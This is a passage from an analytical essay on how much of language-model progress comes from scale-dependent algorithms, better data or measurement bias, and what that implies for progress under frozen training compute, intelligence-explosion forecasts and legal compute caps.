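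The range from 17 to 2.16 million comes from lines that contradict the experiments. Anchoring the line at 10^16 FLOP is fairer because it keeps the loss the researchers measured and varies only the slope beyond it. Anchoring at 10^17, near the largest scale tested, would narrow the resulting range slightly, to roughly 600 to 26,000.

Even the fairer range, from 485 to 35,860, is wide. The low end is 45 times smaller than the headline gain, and the high end exceeds it. But 485 is about 30 times the 15.8 gained from the transformer and mixture of experts at the scale of the ablations. An error of 25 per cent therefore wouldn't overturn the claim that gains grow with compute, though it could overturn the claim that they nearly close the gap. If the two exponents were equal, the early transformer's advantage would stay at about 7 at every budget, and the total gain would be only about 19.

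The statistical margin on the LSTM's exponent is ±0.001, much smaller than the 0.0065 change in this test. However, Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning, the assumed irreducible loss and the choice of text to cause larger errors than the fitting does. They found that moving the irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2 affected the total much less than changing the exponents did. The text and tokeniser may matter more. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for transformers was 0.154, compared with 0.093 here, so it isn't safe to compare an LSTM's slope from one study with a transformer's slope from another.

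A more serious weakness is that the data cover a short range of compute. The researchers fitted their lines to points from 10^16 FLOP upwards, and their largest LSTM run used about 10^17. The LSTM's slope therefore comes from roughly one tenfold increase in compute, and the calculation for 2023 extends it by eight more. Over one tenfold increase, changing the exponent by 0.0065 changes the reducible loss by only about 1.5 per cent. If slightly worse tuning had raised the largest LSTM's reducible loss by that much, the true gap between the exponents would be about a quarter narrower than the measured one, and an error of 5 or 6 per cent could explain the whole gap.

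### Whether the LSTM had a fair trial

The learning-rate tuning could have caused an error of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues searched for the best learning rates in models with hidden widths of 32 to 256 (the width is how many numbers represent each token). The transformers stopped at 256, but the LSTMs went up to 384, so the four widest LSTMs used learning rates extrapolated from narrower ones. Those four strongly affect the slope. Each tuning trial also used only 5 per cent of the recommended training tokens, and the best learning rate for a short run may be wrong for a full one.

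Other choices were reasonable for small models. Leaving out dropout helped the LSTM, and adding a second layer made it worse. The 2017 study that supplied most of the settings had found one-layer LSTMs competitive at around 10 million parameters, a size within the range tested here. But the larger transformers were both wider and deeper, while the larger LSTMs were only wider. Extrapolating the LSTM trend to 10^25 FLOP therefore gives a result for a model with a single enormous layer, which no developer would have built. A deep LSTM might have done better at that scale, even though a second layer didn't help in a small one.

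Gundlach and colleagues warn that undiscovered "golden" settings could shrink the measured gains or even change how they scale. In 2025, a study by Srećković and others found settings that left only a small difference between SGD and Adam for transformers, although researchers had long believed SGD was inherently worse. The field took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and few researchers have made a similar effort for LSTMs. Better settings could only help the LSTM, so on this point the experiment more likely overstated than understated the transformer's advantage.

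### How other recurrent models scale

If processing text one token at a time with a fixed-size memory made loss fall more slowly with compute, modern recurrent models should also fall behind transformers. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* with 380 runs of xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process a training text in parallel, and 292 runs of transformers based on Meta's Llama 2. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The runs used 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the largest exceeded Gundlach and colleagues' compute budget for 2023.

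The xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every budget. If the xLSTM's exponent had been as far below the transformer's as the old LSTM's was, the transformer's reducible loss would have improved by about 30 per cent more than the xLSTM's across those budgets. The xLSTM would then have needed a very large lead at the smallest budget to stay ahead.

Much of the xLSTM's advantage came from needing less computation to process long passages. The computation for attention grows with the square of passage length, and most of the models were trained on passages of 8,192 tokens. Beck and colleagues counted attention's operations in full instead of using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. At a given budget, the best xLSTM was therefore larger than the best transformer. Compared by size, the best models of both kinds fell close to a single line. Under the simpler rule, much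 of the lead would probably disappear, but the xLSTM still wouldn't fall behind the way the old LSTM did.

In *ParaRNN*, a study from Apple, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) used recurrent models closer to the classic design. They simplified the connections that carry memory from one token to the next in the LSTM and a related design, the GRU. They wrote the whole chain of steps as one system of equations and solved it by successive approximation, updating every position at once. Three rounds were enough, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step calculation.

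This speed let them train recurrent models with 7 billion parameters, which reached perplexity comparable to that of similarly sized transformers. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines put the old LSTM's perplexity 75 to 80 per cent above the modern transformer's at budgets of 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP.

Neither study tested the historical LSTM, which may have scaled as badly as the fitted lines suggest. The xLSTM has a redesigned memory cell and, like a transformer, alternates its memory layers with feed-forward layers. But these results make it unlikely that recurrence itself causes a much lower exponent. The old LSTM's poor scaling could instead come from its memory cell, its lack of depth or its training method. In that case, the transformer's advantage would still count as historical progress, but attention wouldn't account for all of it.

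The older comparison by Kaplan and colleagues suggests that passage length also matters, because their LSTMs fell behind only on the later tokens of each 1,024-token passage. They compared models with equal numbers of parameters, not equal compute, so their result doesn't give an exponent for compute. They also found that larger transformers improved more steeply over the course of a passage. The transformer's overall advantage could therefore grow with model size because larger transformers use context better, even if the two designs scale alike on short passages.

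Gundlach and colleagues used passages of 128 tokens, which leave less room for this effect, so their experiment may understate the transformer's advantage on longer text. But they traced the LSTM's errors back only 32 tokens, which gave it little chance to learn connections across a whole passage. Comparing the two designs on only the first 32 tokens of each passage would help show how much of the exponent gap comes from this limit. Without such a test, the results support a difference in exponent between one particular LSTM set-up and the transformer, but not between recurrence and attention in general.

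### Optimisers whose advantage shrinks

Research on optimisers shows that small-scale gains can be misleading. Developers of new optimisers often claim that they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) tested ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that many earlier studies had used a badly tuned AdamW as their baseline. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast, so some of the claimed twofold gains could have come entirely from a weak baseline.

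To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues cycled through each optimiser's settings, tuning one at a time, until the loss stopped improving. No alternative then beat AdamW by more than a factor of 1.4. For the best optimisers, including Muon, the advantage fell to about 1.1 in the 1.2-billion-parameter model, whose longest runs took about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. A scaling law they fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. In the smaller models, the advantage over AdamW grew with the number of training tokens per parameter.

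Poor tuning may cause some of this shrinkage. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that Muon and two similar optimisers kept an advantage of about 1.4 in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they adjusted the learning rate and the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, as the models grew wider. The advantage quickly vanished when they kept both settings constant. When they adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, its advantage at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1.

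The two studies are hard to reconcile fully because they trained on different text and used different batch sizes. Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and ran a full search at that size only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay in their larger models for every optimiser, and found no improvement. That gives some reason to trust their steady gain of 1.4, but neither study tested models with more than 1.4 billion parameters.

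These optimisers probably explain little of the progress made by 2023, because most developers were still using AdamW. But the dispute shows how easily tuning can distort a measured trend. Qiu and colleagues calculate that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2 per cent change in loss can change estimated compute by 40 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted the learning rate to model size for each architecture, but kept weight decay and batch size fixed. If those fixed settings suited large transformers better than large LSTMs, their scaling lines would appear to diverge even if they were actually parallel.

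### When filtering stops helping

A gain from better training text can reverse once a model has enough compute. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared unfiltered random samples of Common Crawl with five filtered versions. They trained models for many passes through each version and measured loss on three fixed collections, two of filtered web pages and one of synthetic text.

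On the smallest sample, 670 million tokens, the unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute. But with enough passes over the data, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. A model with 15 million parameters trained on the unfiltered text showed no sign of catching up with the same model trained on most of the filtered versions.

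The reversal happens because filtering leaves much less to learn from. The strictest filter, which produces DCLM-Baseline, kept only 2.1 per cent of the sample, or about 14 million tokens. Larger models also seem better at learning from bad text. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, a 330-million-parameter model eventually reached a lower loss than without those documents.

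With larger samples, the reversal takes more training. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before the unfiltered text beat RefinedWeb, a less strictly filtered version, about three passes through a 2-billion-token sample, and ten through a 10-billion-token sample. For the full collection of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers project that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP they cite as the best estimate for the largest pre-training runs.

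The projection is very uncertain. Training a 1-billion-parameter model for ten passes through the 10-billion-token sample takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, so the trend has to hold for another nine powers of ten in compute. The full collection also contains a larger share of duplicate documents than the samples, which could make filtering more valuable. Mohri and colleagues don't expect this to change their general conclusion.

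In the August 2026 essay for Forethought, Tillman cites the study as evidence that some improvements may bring little or no gain at the frontier. But the study projects that filtering should keep helping well beyond current budgets, and it gives little reason to think that filtering had stopped helping by 2023. A model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP needs about 370 billion tokens for the best balance of parameters and text, while DCLM-Baseline, even after strict filtering, contains 3.8 trillion.

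The study also adds some evidence that was missing from the argument that better data explains the gap. Patel and Han measured how data affects benchmark scores, while these experiments show that filtering can also reduce loss on fixed texts when compute is limited. However, two of the three test collections came from the same kind of filtering, so the benefit could be smaller for the Wikipedia and newspaper text used for the headline estimate.

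### An experiment that could decide the matter

A better test would train old and new recipes on both old and new text, at several budgets well above 10^19 FLOP. The recipes should include the historical LSTM, a deeper LSTM, an early transformer and a transformer from 2023. Researchers would need to tune every combination equally well at several sizes, including the largest feasible one. They should measure benchmark scores and loss on the headline study's test texts, using both short and long passages. Because the researchers would choose each recipe's budget themselves, the selection bias that Whitfill describes could not affect the results.

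The experiment could be informative without reaching 2023 budgets. Suppose the researchers train an LSTM with 10^21 FLOP and measure how much compute an early-style transformer needs to match it. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines imply about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, a gain of roughly 120. For an LSTM trained with 10^17 FLOP, the same lines imply a gain of about 13. If the advantage doesn't grow with compute, it should still be about 13 at the larger budget. If the true exponent gap is a quarter narrower than measured, the gain at that budget should be about 50, and if it is a quarter wider, about 290. These results differ enough to tell apart even with imperfect tuning.

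The full set of results would also help separate the four explanations:

| Main explanation of the gap | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Gains grow with compute | The historical LSTM falls further behind at each larger budget, with the transformer's advantage roughly tripling for every hundredfold increase |
| The sum leaves things out | Complete old recipes do much worse than the tested components imply, by about the same factor at every budget |
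| Training text improved | New text saves hundreds of times as much compute on the fixed test texts, while new recipes save less than about 25 times |
| The headline rate is too high | The newest recipe with the newest text stays within about 100-fold of the oldest combination at every budget |

A well-funded research group could afford the compute. Beck and colleagues used 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP in total, enough for 320 runs of 10^21 FLOP. Running time is a bigger obstacle, because the historical LSTM processes text one token at a time and makes poor use of modern chips. Danieli and colleagues developed a parallel method, but it is efficient only for LSTMs with simplified connections, so researchers would first have to check in small models that the simplified version scales like the original.

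The result might support more than one explanation. A transformer gain of about 50-fold at 10^21 FLOP would confirm that gains grow with compute, but it would correspond to a total gain of only about 485-fold at the 2023 budget. Better text, untested innovations and bias in the headline estimate would have to account for the remaining factor of 45.

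## How fast progress would be if training compute stopped growing

If training compute stopped growing because of a legal limit or a shortage of money or chips, language models could improve only through better methods and better training text. The four explanations of the gap imply different rates of improvement.

If most past gains came from scaling up a few old ideas, progress would be slow. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop widening, so any further gain would need a new idea.

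If the ablations missed many small innovations, progress would continue, because those innovations help at any amount of compute. Contestants in the nanoGPT speedrun, for instance, kept finding ways to train a small model to a fixed loss in less time.

Progress from better data would also continue as long as developers could improve their training text. Filtering can only select from what people have already written, but developers can keep generating synthetic data.

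If the headline rate is too high because of selection bias, progress was always slower than forecasters believed, and freezing compute would not slow it further. If this bias explained the whole gap, the halving time would be about 17 months whether or not compute budgets grew.

### Tillman's comparison

In the August 2026 essay for Forethought, Tillman compares algorithmic progress from 2017 to 2025 under growing and fixed training compute. Better algorithms gave a gain of about 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, about a third of what the basic 2017 transformer used. These gains correspond to halving times of about 7 and 13 months, so on this estimate a fixed compute budget roughly halves the rate of progress.

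Tillman took his figures from the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, who later lowered their large-scale estimates. The small-budget figure hardly changes. The revised scaling lines give the transformer a 62-fold gain over the LSTM at 10^18 FLOP, and multiplying by 2.6 for the scale-invariant innovations gives about 160.

Most of the 155-fold gain came from the single switch to the transformer, so progress was less steady than a halving time of 13 months suggests. The switch accounts for a factor of about 60 (155 divided by 2.6). A developer who adopted the transformer in 2017 and kept the same budget would have gained only a factor of 2.6 over the next eight years.

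As Tillman points out, the halving time also depends on which budget stays fixed. The second row of this table uses the revised estimates for 2023 budgets, spread over the same eight years:

| Fixed budget | Total gain | Halving time | Gain after the switch to the transformer | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 155 | 13 months | 2.6 | nearly 6 years |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,360 | 8 months | 9.6 | about 2.5 years |

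At the larger budget, progress looks almost as fast as the headline rate even though compute never grows, but most of that gain would have come at once, when the developer switched architectures. A forecaster therefore needs to know how often something as important as the transformer appears, and one example in a decade is very little evidence for estimating that.

The measured gains after the switch probably understate progress, because they leave out better text and any innovations that nobody tested. The experiment with seven recipes and seven collections of text, which also starts after the switch, comes closest to measuring progress at a fixed budget directly. The combined benchmark gain from recipes and text implied a halving time of 18 months, compared with one halving in six years.

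### Whether AI research could accelerate without more compute

The rate of progress at a fixed compute budget matters most in the debate over a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and build better AI researchers, which make the next improvements faster, without additional compute. The returns to research are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if the returns are above 1 and slows if they are below 1.

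Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated these returns by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. Their central estimate for language models was 1.89, with effort measured by the number of published papers. But their efficiency data came from years when training compute was also growing. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, if algorithms improved half as fast at constant training compute, the returns would also halve, which could "very plausibly" prevent an explosion. Halving 1.89 gives about 0.95, just below the threshold.

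Anson Ho similarly argues in his survey for Epoch AI that existing models of an explosion overstate what research alone can achieve, because they credit researchers with gains that may have come from larger training runs. He asks why researchers haven't already found large gains at a fixed budget if such gains are easy to find. But he also thinks that software improves faster than those models assume, which would make an explosion more likely. Overall, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before, but still possible.

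*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes training compute from experiment compute, which could be a separate bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of the contribution of research inputs. If compute is fixed, only the remaining third can grow as AI researchers multiply, which divides the returns by three and puts all their estimates below 1. This calculation assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for missing compute. If they can't, progress stalls however high the returns are.

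How severe this bottleneck is depends on how large the experiments have to be. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from limited data that a software-driven explosion would be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Gains that depend on scale make large experiments more necessary. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

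*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes progress depend on compute even more directly. It forecasts the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In its formula, this length grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. Taken literally, the formula implies that progress would stop as soon as compute stopped growing. But the paper applies the formula to a slowdown based on OpenAI's spending forecasts, so it offers little evidence about a complete stop.

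Tillman argues that scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. He imagines that more innovations become available as training runs grow. Some ideas are useless at 10^18 FLOP but valuable at 10^27, and few people have had enough compute to look for them. Past progress at small compute budgets may therefore be a poor guide to what automated researchers would find at much larger ones. If an explosion began after training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, these researchers might have many ideas to work with that don't help at today's scale.

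This argument mostly makes the outcome more uncertain. Once training compute stops growing, larger scales no longer make new improvements available, so automated researchers would have to rely on whatever earlier researchers had missed at the existing scale. Nobody has measured how much that is. The history of small models is inconclusive evidence, because thousands of researchers have been able to search for improvements to them.

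Better data is another way to make progress without larger runs. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted that many past improvements in training text are of a kind automated researchers could find by training models on different text and comparing the results. The text that does best in small trials may not suit a large model, but this work still looks easier to automate than inventing a new architecture.

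Forethought's essay on data predicts that improving training data will become harder once the text is as good as the best human work. Developers have so far raised quality by filtering human writing and paying experts for demonstrations. To go further, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any person has, which takes a lot of computation. The essay predicts that this would slow each later step by a similar proportion, perhaps 50 per cent, but that data-driven progress could still accelerate.

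### Which rate to put in the model

The October 2026 paper by Tadepalli shows how much the answer depends on the choice of efficiency rate. It combines four estimates and divides the result by the growth of research staff at AI companies, about 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale. The last column here applies the same division to each estimate separately:

| Evidence for the efficiency rate | Rate per year (logarithmic) | Weight | Implied returns |
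|---|---|---|---|
| Falling price of running models, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Headline estimate for language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Image recognition | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Scale-invariant gains in the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | | 1.07 |

An explosion in this model also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough, which Tadepalli considers more likely than efficiency growing fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against treating that share as a probability. Uncertainty about the efficiency rate alone accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

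The lowest rate, 0.09, is too low for progress at a fixed budget because it excludes the switch to the transformer, which saves a great deal of compute even without a larger budget. Tillman's 155-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP works out to 0.63 a year, which would give returns of 0.73. Returns would therefore still be below 1, even assuming another discovery as large as the transformer about every eight years.

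The other three rates may overstate how fast progress would be with fixed training compute, because training compute was growing in the years they cover. Tadepalli gives the most weight to the price of running models because the paper is about how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. But developers can also make a model cheaper to run by training it for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut running costs about tenfold. Some of these savings could also disappear if training budgets were frozen.

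The model deliberately leaves out training and experiment compute as possible bottlenecks. Its even odds therefore depend on the assumption that neither holds research back, which is the point in dispute.

### Rising capability and flat training compute

In a survey published in February 2026, Anson Ho observes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This counts against the scale-dependent explanation. He thinks better data explains the improvement more easily than a few old ideas whose advantage grows with scale, though he adds that better data could itself make scaling more effective.

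OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes a break in that pattern in 2025. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

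One of those ways was training models to reason through a problem before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this was worth about ten times more pre-training compute, though the resulting models cost more to run. Tillman suspects that reasoning training works badly in small models, because a model has to solve a problem occasionally before training can reinforce its success. If he is right, developers in 2025 were using an idea that earlier growth in compute had only recently made practical. One year of fast progress after a long expansion in compute doesn't show how fast progress would be in the fifth year of a freeze.

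Capabilities were still rising quickly in late 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's capability index in November, scoring above the trend for reasoning models that preceded OpenAI's Astra.

It is much less clear whether training compute was still flat. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from the previous summer, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But a company could have trained a larger model without disclosing its compute. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses, based on the memory of the chips Anthropic uses, that its Mythos model may have about 10 trillion parameters and be larger than the Opus models. This is weak evidence, but it suggests the pause may have ended.

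Total compute certainly kept growing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. Even if individual training runs stayed the same size, researchers could run many more experiments and generate much more synthetic data. Ho's observation is therefore good evidence that models can improve for a year or so without larger training runs, but it isn't evidence about what would happen if all compute stopped growing. Public information also can't confirm that the observation still holds for the newest models.

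### Legal limits on training runs

Some proposals for restraining AI would limit the compute used in any training run. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that better algorithms would undermine such a limit. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and small unmonitored groups of chips could eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. He concludes that some restrictions on AI research would probably be necessary to restrain progress for more than a few months.

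Tillman thinks scale-dependence weakens the case for restricting research, because a limit on training runs would also hold back the gains from known algorithms. If a treaty set the limit at 10^24 FLOP and efficiency improved threefold a year, governments would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP within five years to keep the same capability out of reach. At the 1.57-fold yearly rate found in the experiment with seven recipes and seven text datasets, they would have to lower it only to about 10^23. But that experiment used far smaller budgets and didn't cover distillation from existing large models, which could help developers get around the limit.

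The opposite policy, letting training runs grow while slowing research, would be less effective than it seems. Tillman argues that larger runs make good ideas easier to notice. If nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one might have beaten an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and researchers could hardly have overlooked it.

### Tracking progress at fixed budgets

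The most useful evidence would be a yearly record of what the best methods can achieve with the same amount of training compute. Each year, researchers could train new models at 10^20, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, using the latest recipe and training text, and compare them with earlier models at the same budgets. They would need to measure loss on fixed texts as well as benchmark scores, and either exclude distillation or count the compute used to train the larger model being distilled. The largest run would take about 0.2 per cent of Grok 4's training compute, so a leading company could easily afford it.

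If efficiency at every budget improved by only 10 or 15 per cent a year between major discoveries, scaling up old ideas probably drove most past progress. A steady threefold improvement a year would show that progress doesn't need larger runs. If efficiency improved faster at 10^24 FLOP than at 10^20, Tillman's idea of newly opened pools would look more plausible. Swapping the old and new text at each budget would show how much of the gain came from data. The record would have to cover several years, because a single discovery like the transformer could account for most of the gain in a shorter one.

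Even this record wouldn't show how much the researchers depended on compute for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill propose giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and comparing the innovations they find. If those with small budgets found nearly as many improvements that also worked in large models, a shortage of compute would be much less likely to stop automated research from accelerating.
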